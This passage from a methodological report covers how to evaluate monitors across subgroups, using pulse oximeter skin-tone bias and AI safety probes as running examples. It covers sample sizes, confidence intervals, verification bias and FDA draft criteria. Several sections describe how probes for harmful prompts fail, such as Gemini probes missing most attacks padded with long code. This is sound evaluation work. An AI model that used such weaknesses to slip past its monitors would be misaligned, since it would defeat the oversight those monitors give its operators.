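A proxy is a recorded variable that stands in for the condition the evaluator wants to study. Race and ethnicity often stand in for skin tone. Of 23 oximeter studies in the review *Impact of Skin Pigmentation on Pulse Oximetry Blood Oxygenation*, 13 classified patients by race, three by ethnicity, three by both and only four by skin tone. *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites* attributes this to hospitals not routinely measuring skin pigment or recording it consistently.

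Marlar, Knabe and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race*, had data on both race and skin tone for 579 surgical patients in California. Patients described their own race, and research staff graded their skin from 0 to 10 against a chart of hands. Scores ranged from 1 to 9 for Black patients (median 6) and from 1 to 6 for White patients (median 2). If a hospital subtracted a point from every Black patient's oximeter reading to correct for pigment, it would introduce an error for those with light skin.

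The team found no clinically significant effect of skin tone itself, but this is weak evidence that there is none. On average, the oximeter read 0.53 points too low on patients with a skin-tone score of 1 and 0.39 points too high on those with a score of 6. Marlar and colleagues dismissed such differences because they were within the device's expected accuracy, but a gap of about one point can double the miss rate. The study could not test this because only 20 of its 4,030 paired measurements showed occult hypoxaemia and only 25 patients had scores of 6 or more. All the patients came from trials sponsored by Masimo, which makes the oximeter technology.

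An evaluator who has recorded both race and skin tone can check which one the error varies with. If pigment is the cause, the error should change with skin tone among patients of the same race, and should differ little between races among patients with the same skin tone. If it still differs between races, something else that varies with race may be involved. Even a direct measurement of skin tone can be only a partial proxy for the pigment that the oximeter's light passes through. In the English intensive care study, Martin and colleagues measured skin tone on the back of the hand, but the light passes through the fingertip.

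### Grouping by a consequence of the signal

Grouping data by the sensor's own reading can make an accurate sensor look biased. Suppose the temperature in a vaccine refrigerator varies around 5 degrees with a standard deviation of 2, and an unbiased sensor has random errors with a standard deviation of 1. If both follow a bell curve, the true temperature behind a reading of 10 degrees is on average 9. The refrigerator is at 9 degrees more often than at 11, so a reading of 10 more often comes from an error of +1 than from one of −1. An engineer who grouped the data by reading would conclude that the sensor reads too high when the refrigerator is warm and too low when it is cold. Grouping by the reference temperature would show an average error of zero in every group.

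Decisions based on the signal cause the same problem. Suppose two patients both have a true oxygen level of 92 percent, but the oximeter happens to read 90 for one and 94 for the other, so a nurse gives oxygen only to the first. An evaluator who later grouped the readings by whether the patient received oxygen would find that the oximeter read too low on treated patients and too high on untreated ones, although the treatment had no effect on the device. To avoid this, evaluators should group by circumstances that the signal could not have influenced, such as the patient's age or room temperature.

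### Labels that exist only for flagged cases

Checking a case costs money, so operators often check only the cases that the monitor flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts are attacks. The monitor flags 60 of the attacks and 200 harmless prompts, and reviewers read those 260. They find 60 attacks, all flagged, so the miss rate appears to be zero. The true miss rate is 40 percent, because the other 40 attacks are in prompts that nobody reviewed. Medical statisticians call this verification bias.

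To estimate the true rate, the operator has to check some unflagged cases too. A random tenth of the 9,740 unflagged prompts would contain about four attacks, which implies about 40 in total. This estimate is rough, because the sample could easily contain two or seven by chance. The operator also has to multiply the number of attacks found in the sample by ten before calculating the miss rate. Suppose the monitor misses 40 of 100 attacks among short prompts and 40 of 100 among long ones, but reviewers read every unflagged short prompt and only a tenth of the unflagged long ones. Without the multiplication, the calculated miss rate would be 40 percent for short prompts and 4 out of 64, or 6 percent, for long ones.

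Hospital records have a similar gap. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* (Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of emergency patients with chronic lung disease in which only 1.1 percent had an arterial blood test. A doctor reassured by a falsely high oximeter reading may not order the test, and the records then won't show that the reading was wrong. The English intensive care study largely avoided this problem because staff were already drawing arterial blood from its patients.

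### Unequal testing

Labels can also be missing more often in one group than in another. Chang and colleagues note that builders of medical models often label untested patients as healthy. In MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of US hospital records, they compared about 338,000 admissions of White patients with about 80,000 of Black patients. Black patients were significantly less likely to get several common tests, including blood cultures, chest X-rays and arterial blood tests. The groups may have differed in risk, so this does not prove that doctors tested too few Black patients. The team therefore uses "undertesting" only when patients at equal risk are tested at different rates.

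A monitor can look better in a group that doctors undertest. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have an obvious form of a disease and 50 have a subtle form. In both groups, the monitor flags 45 of the obvious cases and 20 of the subtle ones, so its true miss rate is 35 percent. Doctors test everyone in the first group but only the obvious cases in the second.

| | Recorded cases | Recorded misses | Apparent miss rate |
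|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone tested | 100 | 35 | 35% |
| Only obvious cases tested | 50 | 5 | 10% |

In the second group, the 20 subtle cases that the monitor correctly flagged also count as false alarms.

Incomplete labels can harm a monitor as well as its evaluation. In simulations, Chang and colleagues trained models on such labels and tested them against the true ones. The gap between the two groups' AUCs widened when doctors undertested the higher-risk group, but it was at most 0.01 when they undertested the lower-risk group, because that group had few cases to miss.

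### Changing only the condition

In a paired test, the evaluator runs the monitor on two versions of each case that differ only in the condition. For example, the evaluator could write 200 short attacks and make a long version of each by adding harmless text.

| | Long version caught | Long version missed |
|---|---|---|
| Short version caught | 135 | 45 |
| Short version missed | 5 | 15 |

The miss rate rises from 10 percent (20 of 200) to 30 percent (60 of 200). If the monitor always gives the same verdict on the same text, the added text caused it to miss 45 attacks that it would have caught and to catch five that it would have missed. Difficult attacks can't explain the increase, because each attack appears in both versions. An attack with a wrong label has the same wrong label both times. The evaluator can read the 45 newly missed attacks to see what they have in common.

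A paired test can mislead because the change may affect more than the condition. The long-prompt tests of the Gemini probes surrounded requests with program code, so those prompts differed from short ones in subject as well as length. An evaluator could separate the effects of subject and length by adding the same amount of ordinary prose instead. In the tests with typing errors, a few edits may have changed what the user was asking for.

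Because researchers cannot change a patient's skin colour for a test, they have compared dark and light skin on the same animal, put an artificial pigment in the light's path, and changed the light source on the same person.

### The pigment experiment on pigs

Hampshire pigs have patches of dark skin next to patches of light skin. Putcha and colleagues attached identical oximeters of their own design to neighbouring dark and light patches, then reduced the oxygen in the air the pig breathed until its blood oxygen fell from 100 to about 70 percent. They took about ten arterial blood samples during each run. Because both oximeters were on the same animal at the same time, differences in heart rate, haemoglobin or true oxygen level could not explain a difference between their readings.

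For each patch, the team plotted R, the ratio of red to infrared pulses from which an oximeter calculates its reading, against the true oxygen level. R should rise as oxygen falls. It rose less on dark skin, so an oximeter would read too high, and the error would grow as the animal's oxygen level fell. If a device used the formula 110 − 25 × R, for example, a rise in R from 0.6 to 1.2 would lower the reading from 95 to 80 percent. If pigment limited the rise to 1.1, the reading would fall only to 82.5 percent. The response to infrared light was largely the same on both kinds of skin, which suggests that the error comes from the red light.

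After the team discarded a run in which the devices had not stuck properly, the usable data were six pairs of recordings from only two pigs, four from one and two from the other. The experiment can't show how large the error is in people. The sensors measured light reflected from the torso or ears, not light that had passed through a finger. Putcha and colleagues also could not rule out differences in blood supply between the patches of skin. They used the same lamp brightness on both patches, so the signal from dark skin was weaker, and they excluded stretches of recording with a poor signal. If pigment made the signal poor, this exclusion partly grouped the data by a consequence of the condition.

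### The comparison of laser and LED oximeters

If the bias arises because light-emitting diodes (LEDs) emit a band of red wavelengths, it should disappear with a laser, which emits almost a single wavelength. Pologe, You and colleagues tested this prediction on a laboratory bench and then on volunteers (*Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, 2025).

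In a bench test, researchers pumped human blood through artificial fingers at eight oxygen levels. At each level they took one reading through a clear glass slide and another through a slide coated with nail polish, which, like melanin, absorbs shorter red wavelengths more strongly. With the polish, the LED oximeter read too high, and the error grew as the oxygen level fell. The laser oximeter's readings did not shift. Only the slide changed between the two readings, so the polish must have caused the LED error. However, the researchers tested nail polish rather than skin, and they used only one polish and one LED model.

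For the second test, the team recruited nine volunteers with very light skin and nine with very dark skin. Each wore two LED oximeters and four laser prototypes at the same time while breathing air with less and less oxygen. The table shows the average error relative to arterial blood measurements, in percentage points.

| Oximeter | Light skin | Dark skin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masimo Rad-97 (LED) | 2.27 | 3.07 | 0.80 |
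| Medtronic PM1000N (LED) | 1.03 | 3.25 | 2.22 |
| Laser prototypes | −0.01 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The light-skinned and dark-skinned volunteers were different people, so the LED differences, taken by themselves, could come from something other than pigment, such as blood flow in the fingers. The laser readings make this less likely. They came from the same people at the same moments, so any other cause would have to disturb LEDs much more than lasers.

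Besides their light source, the laser and LED devices differed in maker, calibration and the finger they sat on. The team pushed each finger all the way into the laser clips, so that the light passed near the base of the nail, and followed the manufacturers' instructions for the other devices. In people with dark skin, the finger is often much darker just behind the nail than under it, so the position of a clip affects how much pigment the light meets. The team used only data for which the laser device detected a strong enough pulse, so the result may not apply to patients with poor circulation. With nine people in each group, a difference of 0.27 points is too uncertain to support the claim in the title that lasers eliminate the effect. Four of the five authors worked for the company that owns the prototypes. A stricter test would put an LED and a laser in the same clip, with the same detector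 and calibration procedure, and alternate between them on one finger.

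## How many cases does each group need?

The number depends on what the evaluator wants to show. Five true events will usually reveal a near-total failure in a group. Telling a 2 percent miss rate from a 10 percent one takes about 135 events in each group. Showing that a false alarm rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 harmless cases with no false alarms. These figures are for independent cases, so ten readings from one patient count as fewer than ten cases.

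A few cases are enough to find a large failure, because a working monitor would hardly ever miss most of them. The Gemini attention probe, which missed 88 percent of long attacks, would have an 89 percent chance of missing at least four out of five. A probe with a true miss rate of 10 percent would miss that many in only about one of every 2,200 sets of five. An evaluator with only a handful of cases from some condition should therefore still look at them separately.

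### What a clean result allows

A group with no errors can still have a substantial error rate. If a monitor misses a share m of events, it gets through n independent events without a miss with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. The upper 95 percent confidence limit is the value of m at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Cases without an error | Upper limit on the true error rate |
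|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For large n, the limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug safety investigators apply it to side effects that nobody observed in a trial, including within age and gender subgroups.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to tests of whether language models comply with harmful requests. AdvBench, a widely used test, has 520 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would have a 59 percent chance of giving none on this test. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, fewer than the 2,995 needed to rule out a rate of one in 1,000.

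A good monitor can fail this test. If its actual false alarm rate is 0.05 percent, half the limit, it has only a 22 percent chance of producing no false alarms in 2,995 harmless cases. The evaluator could instead allow at most one false alarm in about 4,740 cases, which gives the same assurance and raises the monitor's chance of passing to 31 percent. The evaluator must set the number of cases in advance, because adding cases until the monitor passes will eventually let some bad monitors pass.

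### Exact and Wilson intervals

When a group does contain errors, the evaluator needs an interval around the observed rate. The textbook formula is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the observed error rate. If there are no errors, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty. More cases do not reliably fix the formula. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often it includes a true rate of 0.5 percent. With 591 cases it does so 94.5 percent of the time, but with 592 only 79.2 percent. This is because a sample with exactly one error gives an upper limit just above 0.5 percent with 591 cases and just below it with 592, and about 15 percent of samples contain exactly one error.

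The exact interval, also called Clopper-Pearson, is calculated from the probability of each error count. For k errors in n cases, its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer errors would occur 2.5 percent of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which k or more would. The Wilson interval contains every candidate rate r for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n) of r. Because the spread is calculated from r, the interval keeps a sensible width even when there are no errors.

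| Method | 0 misses in 50 | 5 misses in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0 to 0% | 1.7 to 18.3% |
| Wilson | 0 to 7.1% | 4.3 to 21.4% |
| Exact | 0 to 7.1% | 3.3 to 21.8% |

The exact upper limit for a clean result rises from 5.8 to 7.1 percent here because a two-sided interval splits the 5 percent chance of error equally between the two ends, while the earlier limit put all of it at one end.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared these methods on simulated tests of language models. With 100 questions, the textbook 95 percent interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend Wilson or a Bayesian interval and consider the exact one too wide, whereas Kaur wants laboratories to report the exact one. Wilson sometimes contains the true rate less often than its stated confidence, which never happens with the exact interval.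 For example, if a monitor has no misses in 50 events, the one-sided 95 percent Wilson limit is 5.1 percent. A monitor that misses 5.2 percent of events would still produce this result 7 percent of the time, more than the 5 percent that the stated confidence allows. An evaluator who has to show that a group's error rate is below a limit should therefore use the exact method. Wilson is fine for plotting the error rates of many groups.

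### Telling two groups apart

To plan a comparison, the evaluator chooses how large a difference the test should detect and with what probability, called its power. For a test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power, the approximate number of events per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [m₁(1 − m₁) + m₂(1 − m₂)] / (m₁ − m₂)²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power.

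| True miss rates | Events needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 |
| 2% and 10% | 135 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 10% and 50% | 17 |

With 135 events per group, the evaluator would expect about 3 misses in one group and 13 or 14 in the other. Exact tests suit such small counts better, but they need roughly 160 events per group.

With 30 events per group, the same test would detect the difference between 2 and 10 percent about a quarter of the time. Finding "no significant difference" between groups of that size is therefore very weak evidence that the monitor works equally well in both. Testing each case in both conditions, such as with a short and a long version of each attack, can reduce the number of cases needed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this kind of pairing for comparing two language models. If the results on the two versions have a correlation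 of 0.5 and similar spread, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

### Repeated readings from one source

Readings from one patient, or prompts written from one template, tend to be right or wrong together. The usual correction is to divide the number of readings by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of readings per source, and ρ is the correlation between readings from the same source. In one of Kaur's examples, ten templates produce 25 prompts each and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is then 3.4, so the 250 prompts give about as much information as 74 independent ones. The English oximeter study had about 12 pairs of readings per patient. If errors from the same patient had a correlation of 0.3, the study's 11,018 pairs would give about as much information as 2,500 independent pairs.

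Extra readings from the same sources soon stop helping, because the effective number of readings can't exceed the number of sources divided by ρ, the correlation between readings from the same source. The international oximeter standard requires at least ten volunteers. With ten volunteers and a ρ of 0.3, the effective number can't exceed 33, and one unusual volunteer can affect whether the device passes.

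The choice of what to count can change the conclusion considerably. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested whether an AI evaluation procedure reports faults where none exist, and found no false findings on 20 components. That puts the upper limit on the rate of false findings at 13.9 percent, below the 20 percent that the plan allowed. Counting each component once under each set of conditions would give 54 clean results and a limit of 5.4 percent, but those results are not independent, so the paper bases its claim on the 20 components.

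The same problem affects one of the best results in the Gemini tests, that of a probe that missed none of the long attacks. Kramár and colleagues had 436 usable long attacks, but they probably tested 231, because nearly all their published miss rates are multiples of 1/231 (87.88 percent is 203 of 231). If these attacks were independent, the upper limit on the miss rate would be 1.3 percent. But the team placed requests at the start of the program code, before its last part, and at the end. If each request appeared in all three positions and the probe treated all three alike, there were only 77 independent attacks, and the limit is 3.8 percent.

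Once the data are collected, the evaluator can estimate the effect of dependence from the results. Miller did this for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Correcting for dependence tripled the standard error, which measures how much the score would vary between samples, so the questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. The correction needs many sources, such as passages. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, notes that the corrected errors are also too small with fewer than about 50 sources. With 11 to 20 sources, a test meant to give 5 percent false findings gives 8 to 12 percent.

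### How to divide the cases among groups

Labels cost money, so an evaluator may be able to afford only 1,000 labelled events. The best way to divide them depends on whether the pooled miss rate or the worst group matters more. The variance of the pooled estimate is

w₁²S₁²/n₁ + w₂²S₂²/n₂ + … + wₖ²Sₖ²/nₖ

where w is a group's share of events in use, n is the number of events sampled from it, and S = √(m(1 − m)) is the spread of single results in a group with miss rate m. One more event lowers a group's term by about w²S²/n². At the best division this reduction is equal in all groups, since otherwise moving an event from one group to another would help. Each n must therefore be proportional to w × S. This is Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman described in 1934. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that the same derivation gives n proportional to w alone, called proportional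 allocation, if the evaluator minimises a bound that holds whatever the miss rates are.

The table compares these methods on the earlier example, where 5 percent of events occur under a rare condition. The monitor misses 80 percent of those events and 2 percent of the others. The last two columns give standard errors in percentage points.

| Division of 1,000 events | Ordinary | Rare | Error of pooled rate | Error of rare group's rate |
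|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 950 | 50 | 0.52 | 5.7 |
| Neyman | 869 | 131 | 0.48 | 3.5 |
| Equal | 500 | 500 | 0.60 | 1.8 |

Compared with proportional allocation, equal allocation makes the pooled estimate slightly worse but the rare group's estimate three times as precise. Optimising the pooled estimate also brought only a modest gain in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026). The mean squared error was about 91 percent of that under simple random sampling for both equal and proportional allocation, and 84 percent for approximate Neyman allocation.

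Neyman allocation also requires the miss rates, which are what the evaluator is trying to find out. As *TS-Neyman* (2026) notes, evaluators have to learn the spreads from the same samples they use for the estimate. In a small group, the estimated spread can be badly wrong. If a monitor misses 10 percent of events under some condition, a pilot sample of ten events has a 35 percent chance of containing no misses. The estimated spread would then be zero, and the formula would assign that group no further events. A minimum number of events per group prevents this. *Quasi-Monte Carlo with one categorical variable* (2025) similarly finds that, in a related numerical simulation problem, near-equal allocation minimises the worst-case loss when the variances are unknown.

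*Minimax-Regret Sample Selection in Randomized Experiments* (2024) compares allocations by the decisions they lead to. Proportional sampling was the safe choice when one decision applied to everyone. It did worse when decisions could differ by group, especially if the decision-maker cared most about the worst-off group.

After oversampling, the evaluator has to reweight the results to estimate the pooled rate. In the equal sample, the raw miss rate is 41 percent, and weighting each group by its share of events in use gives a pooled rate of 5.9 percent. Oversampling also requires a way to find the rare cases. If the condition accounts for 5 percent of events, an evaluator who samples events at random needs about 2,700 to get 135 from the rare group, so searching for such cases or creating them often takes less work.

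### With enough groups, one will look bad

If a monitor works equally well in every group and an evaluator runs 20 independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. A sceptic can therefore object that grouping will always produce a failure to report.

The best-known demonstration comes from ISIS-2, a trial that gave about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks either daily aspirin for a month or no aspirin. As Peto (2011) recounts in *Current misconception 3*, 804 people died with aspirin and 1,016 without, a 23 percent reduction that was far too large to be due to chance. The investigators then divided the patients by star sign and combined the signs with the least promising results.

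| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths without aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All others | 654 | 869 |

Aspirin seemed useless for people born under Libra or Gemini but seemed to halve deaths among Capricorns. If someone had named Libra and Gemini in advance, a result this poor would have had less than a 2 percent chance. But the investigators chose that pair from 66 possible pairs of signs after seeing the results.

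Such mistakes can affect patients. According to *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses*, a 1978 trial of 585 patients, only 179 of them women, suggested that aspirin did not prevent strokes in women who had recently had a transient ischaemic attack (a minor stroke). The US drug regulator approved aspirin for this use in men only, and did not include women until 1998.

The objection is weaker when the difference between groups is large. A drug that helps most patients probably helps nearly everyone to some extent, so a result in which one subgroup appears not to benefit is suspect. A monitor, however, can fail completely in a condition absent from its training data. If a probe normally misses 10 percent of attacks, the probability that it misses four of five long ones by chance is 0.0005. Multiplying by 20 to account for the number of groups raises this to only 0.01. Peto also warns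 that ordinary subgroup tests are so insensitive that they often overlook real differences.

### What each remedy misses

Evaluators can reduce false findings by naming the groups before they see the results. Peto recommends naming one group, along with the direction of the expected difference, and warns that a list of several can still mislead. For a monitor, the list might include prompt length, because averaging over many tokens is known to dilute a probe's score. The list will omit any condition that nobody suspected. An evaluator can still examine such a condition, but should treat the result as a reason to collect more data. This caution matters most when a search algorithm found the group, since the algorithm may have tried thousands of others.

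Correcting for the number of tests makes each test stricter. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5 percent significance threshold by the number of tests, so each of 20 tests has to meet a 0.25 percent threshold. Another remedy is to confirm each finding on fresh data. The table shows the results for 20 independent comparisons with 135 events in each group. The middle column covers the case where one condition raises the miss rate from 2 to 10 percent, and the last column covers the case where no condition has any effect.

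| Procedure | Chance of finding the bad condition | Chance of any false finding |
|---|---|---|
| Each test at the 5% level | 80% | 64% |
| Bonferroni | 41% | 5% |
| Half the data to find, half to confirm | 26% | 2.5% |
| All the data to find, 135 new events per side to confirm | 64% | 2.5% |

A test with the Bonferroni correction would regain 80 percent power with about 256 events per side. Splitting a small data set in half misses the most real failures, so it is better to collect new events only for the groups that looked bad.

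*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers two less strict corrections and applies them to every comparison, not just those the user wants to report. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 5 percent divided by 20, the next with 5 percent divided by 19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among all findings. It detects more when many groups are bad, but is hardly better than Bonferroni when only one is.

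Evaluators can also apply a correction to the risk of overlooking a failure. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) does this for new kinds of misbehaviour. It sets a maximum number of kinds in advance and assumes that auditors will notice any kind that appears at least ten times. It then divides a total risk of 5 percent, the chance of overlooking at least one kind, across all the kinds. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, a single kind would have to occur in 0.016 percent of conversations for the auditors to be 95 percent sure of noticing it. With 20 kinds, the required rate for each rises only to 0.021 percent.

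If the monitor must pass in every group, the evaluator doesn't need to correct for the number of groups, because a bad group passes by luck at most 5 percent of the time, however many good groups there are. But a good monitor then has many chances to fail. If its true false alarm rate is 0.01 percent and it must handle 3,000 harmless cases in each of 20 groups without a false alarm, it will pass about once in 400 attempts. To pass good monitors more often, the evaluator would need to use larger groups and allow a few false alarms in each.

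Partial pooling moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, by more when the group is small:

estimate = average + b × (group's rate − average), with b = T² / (T² + S²/n)

T is the standard deviation of the groups' true miss rates, and S²/n is the variance due to chance. If the average miss rate is 5 percent and T is 3 points, a group with 4 misses in 20 events gets an estimate of 9 percent instead of 20. A group with 40 misses in 200 events gets 17 percent. Peto's advice to give little weight to subgroup results is an extreme version of this adjustment, with b close to zero.

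Pooling can hide a severe failure in a small group. With the same values, 16 misses in 20 events would give an estimate of 26 percent instead of 80, because the formula assumes that rates far from the average are almost impossible. An evaluator should therefore report the raw counts beside the pooled estimates. For groups that combine several attributes, such as age and skin tone, *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) fits one model to all the groups. Its estimates were considerably more accurate than those made separately for each group, even for groups with fewer than 25 cases. Such a model can still miss a failure that occurs only in one rare combination, because it has few cases of that combination to learn from.

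If the condition lies on a scale, such as temperature, prompt length or skin tone, the evaluator can skip the groups and fit a curve of the error against it, as the English oximeter study did. One test of the slope then replaces many tests of groups and uses more of the information. If the condition follows a bell curve and the error changes steadily with it, splitting the cases at the median loses about as much precision as discarding a third of them. But a straight line will miss a failure in the middle of the range or an effect that reverses. The Mazda in the night-time braking tests did best at the middle light level, so a line through its results could suggest that light hardly mattered. A flexible curve can follow such a reversal, but only with enough cases along the whole scale.

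## How should the grouped results decide whether and how a monitor is used?

An evaluator should limit the error in every group where a failure could do serious harm, and use the average only to choose among monitors that meet those limits, because good results in common conditions can outweigh a failure in a rare one. Limiting only the difference between groups is not enough, because a monitor that works equally badly in all of them can pass. A monitor whose error exceeds the limit in one condition may still be useful if, in that condition, the operator changes its threshold, adds a second monitor or stops relying on it.

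### Four decision rules

Suppose a company can choose between four monitors, and 5 percent of events happen under a rare condition.

| Monitor | Missed, ordinary conditions | Missed, rare condition | Weighted average | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 80% | 5.9% | 78 points |
| B | 8% | 10% | 8.1% | 2 points |
| C | 3% | 15% | 3.6% | 12 points |
| D | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 points |

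C has the lowest weighted average, B has the lowest worst-group error and D has the smallest difference between groups. If the company limits error to 10 percent in every group, only B passes. With a limit of 20 percent, B and C both pass, and the company can choose C for its lower average.

Out of 1,000 events, C misses 36 and B misses 81, so the company needs a good reason to prefer B. B would miss fewer events than C only if the rare condition grew to more than half of all events. If the mix stays the same, a miss in the rare condition would have to do more than 19 times as much harm as a miss in the common one to justify choosing B. The company can include such judgements in the weights, as the Gemini team did for false alarms on everyday prompts. It might also prefer B for fairness. If the rare condition is a patient's skin colour, C puts the same people at extra risk every time, and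 fewer misses overall do not compensate them.

A limit on the difference between groups addresses fairness directly, but the company could meet it by making a monitor worse. For example, it could eliminate A's difference by discarding four-fifths of A's flags in ordinary conditions, which would help nobody. This limit therefore makes sense only with a limit on the error itself.

Worst-group error doesn't have this loophole, but it is sensitive to chance. If a monitor misses 10 percent of events in each of 20 groups, and each group has 50 events, the worst observed rate will typically be about 18 percent. The company therefore has to decide in advance what to do when a result is uncertain. For example, five misses in 50 events are compatible with a true miss rate from 3 to 22 percent, so they don't show whether the monitor meets a limit of 15 percent. A strict rule would reject the monitor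 until more data show that it meets the limit, and a lenient rule would accept it until more data show that it doesn't.

### Thirty-four oximeters under four rules

In the preprint *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment*, Hughes, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied four rules to 34 pulse oximeters. They lowered the blood oxygen of healthy adults in steps and compared each device's readings with measurements from arterial blood. They tested each device on at least 24 participants, at least a quarter of whom had dark skin. Two of the rules came from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and two from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States.

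| Rule | What it limits | Oximeters that passed |
|---|---|---|
| ISO standard of 2017 | Overall RMSE, at most 4 points | 28 |
| FDA guidance of 2013 | Overall RMSE, at most 3 points | 22 |
| Expected new ISO standard | Overall RMSE and the difference in bias between skin tones | 21 |
| Expected new FDA guidance | The same two quantities, with different criteria | 1 |

Of the 34 devices, 21 passed the new ISO rules and only one passed the new FDA rules, although both sets of rules had the same aim. Only 11 of the 34 read higher on dark skin than on light skin across the whole range of oxygen levels, and more devices passed when the team used larger groups of participants, so failing the FDA rules doesn't by itself show that a device has a skin-tone bias.

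Hughes and colleagues simulated different selections of participants and found that 18 devices could pass or fail depending on who took part. A manufacturer could exploit this by repeating the study. If a device passes with 30 percent of possible groups, three attempts give it a 66 percent chance of passing at least once.

### The FDA's draft criteria

FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft of non-binding recommendations published in January, proposes that manufacturers test at least 150 healthy adults and collect at least 3,000 pairs of readings. Manufacturers would use the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten shades, to divide participants into three groups (shades 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10), each with at least a quarter of the participants. They would also measure the skin tone angle where the sensor sits.

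| Quantity | Limit when true oxygen is 70 to 85% | Limit when true oxygen is above 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Largest difference in bias between two skin-tone groups | 3.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Difference in bias for a 100-degree change in skin tone angle | 3.5 points | 1.5 points |

The overall RMSE must also be below 3 points. The manufacturer has to show with 95 percent confidence that the device meets each limit, so this is a strict rule in the sense described above.

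Because of the confidence requirement, a device with no bias can fail if the study is too small. Suppose an oximeter has no skin-tone bias, but its average error varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With eight participants in each of three groups, the 95 percent interval for the difference between two groups extends about 1.47 points either way. The whole interval would fit within the 1.5-point limit only if the observed difference were below 0.03 points, so the device would pass only about 3 percent of the time. With 50 participants in each group, the interval extends 0.59 points either way and the device would almost always pass.

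The limits also allow some serious differences. In the earlier example of a patient with a true oxygen level of 92 percent, a difference of 1.5 points between skin tones would give miss rates of about 8 percent on light skin and 27 percent on dark skin. The English intensive care study found the same pattern with differences of 1.5 points or less, so a device could be just under the FDA's limit and still have a much higher miss rate on dark skin.

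The draft limits how much bias can differ between groups but not the spread of errors within each group. If dark-skinned participants supply 30 percent of the readings and the RMSE for everyone else is 2 points, the RMSE for dark-skinned participants could reach about 4.5 points before the overall RMSE exceeded 3. The FDA asks for plots that show each skin-tone group in a different colour, so a reviewer could see the wider spread, but no criterion would require the reviewer to reject the device.

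The choice of skin-tone measure can also affect the result. *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* found that a different subjective colour scale often classified people as dark-skinned when a spectrophotometer did not. Such misclassification can hide a difference between groups. The FDA tries to prevent it by requiring at least half of the darkest group to have an angle of −50 degrees or lower.

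### Objections to the draft and its current status

*Stakeholders* (Al-Faruque, 2025), a report on the public comments, describes opposition from manufacturers. Two industry groups, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, called 150 participants arbitrary and warned that testing laboratories lacked the capacity for studies that large, which could cause shortages. The new ISO standard was to recommend 24 participants, and FDA officials had outlined an increase from 10 to 24 at an earlier advisory meeting, according to the Star Tribune. Medtronic, which makes oximeters, wanted the FDA to wait for the ISO standard and follow it closely.

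The objection to a fixed number is partly right. If the oximeter in the example above varied half as much from person to person, a comparison of two groups of eight would succeed about 96 percent of the time. The draft partly allows for this, because it says that the right number depends on the device's accuracy and variability, and it suggests studies that adjust their size as data arrive. But 24 participants are too few to show that a more variable device meets a 1.5-point limit. A regulator that wants smaller studies would have to accept a looser limit, less confidence or more rejections of good devices.

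AdvaMed also argued that strict tests could lead makers of home oximeters to sell them as wellness products, without seeking FDA authorisation. Doing so may have become easier. Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* reports that a January 2026 policy lets some wearables that estimate blood oxygen count as wellness products if they avoid diagnoses and clinical thresholds. A stricter rule for medical oximeters could then leave more people using devices that no regulator has checked.

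Other critics thought the draft was too lenient. Michael Lipnick, one of the researchers on the 34-oximeter study, told KFF Health News before the draft was published that industry pushback would keep tests under real-world conditions out of the guidance. The main study in the draft does use healthy volunteers. Philip Bickler, another researcher on the oximeter study, said that pigment and poor circulation together worsen oximeter performance, so a device could pass in healthy people with dark skin and fail in patients with both dark skin and cold fingers.

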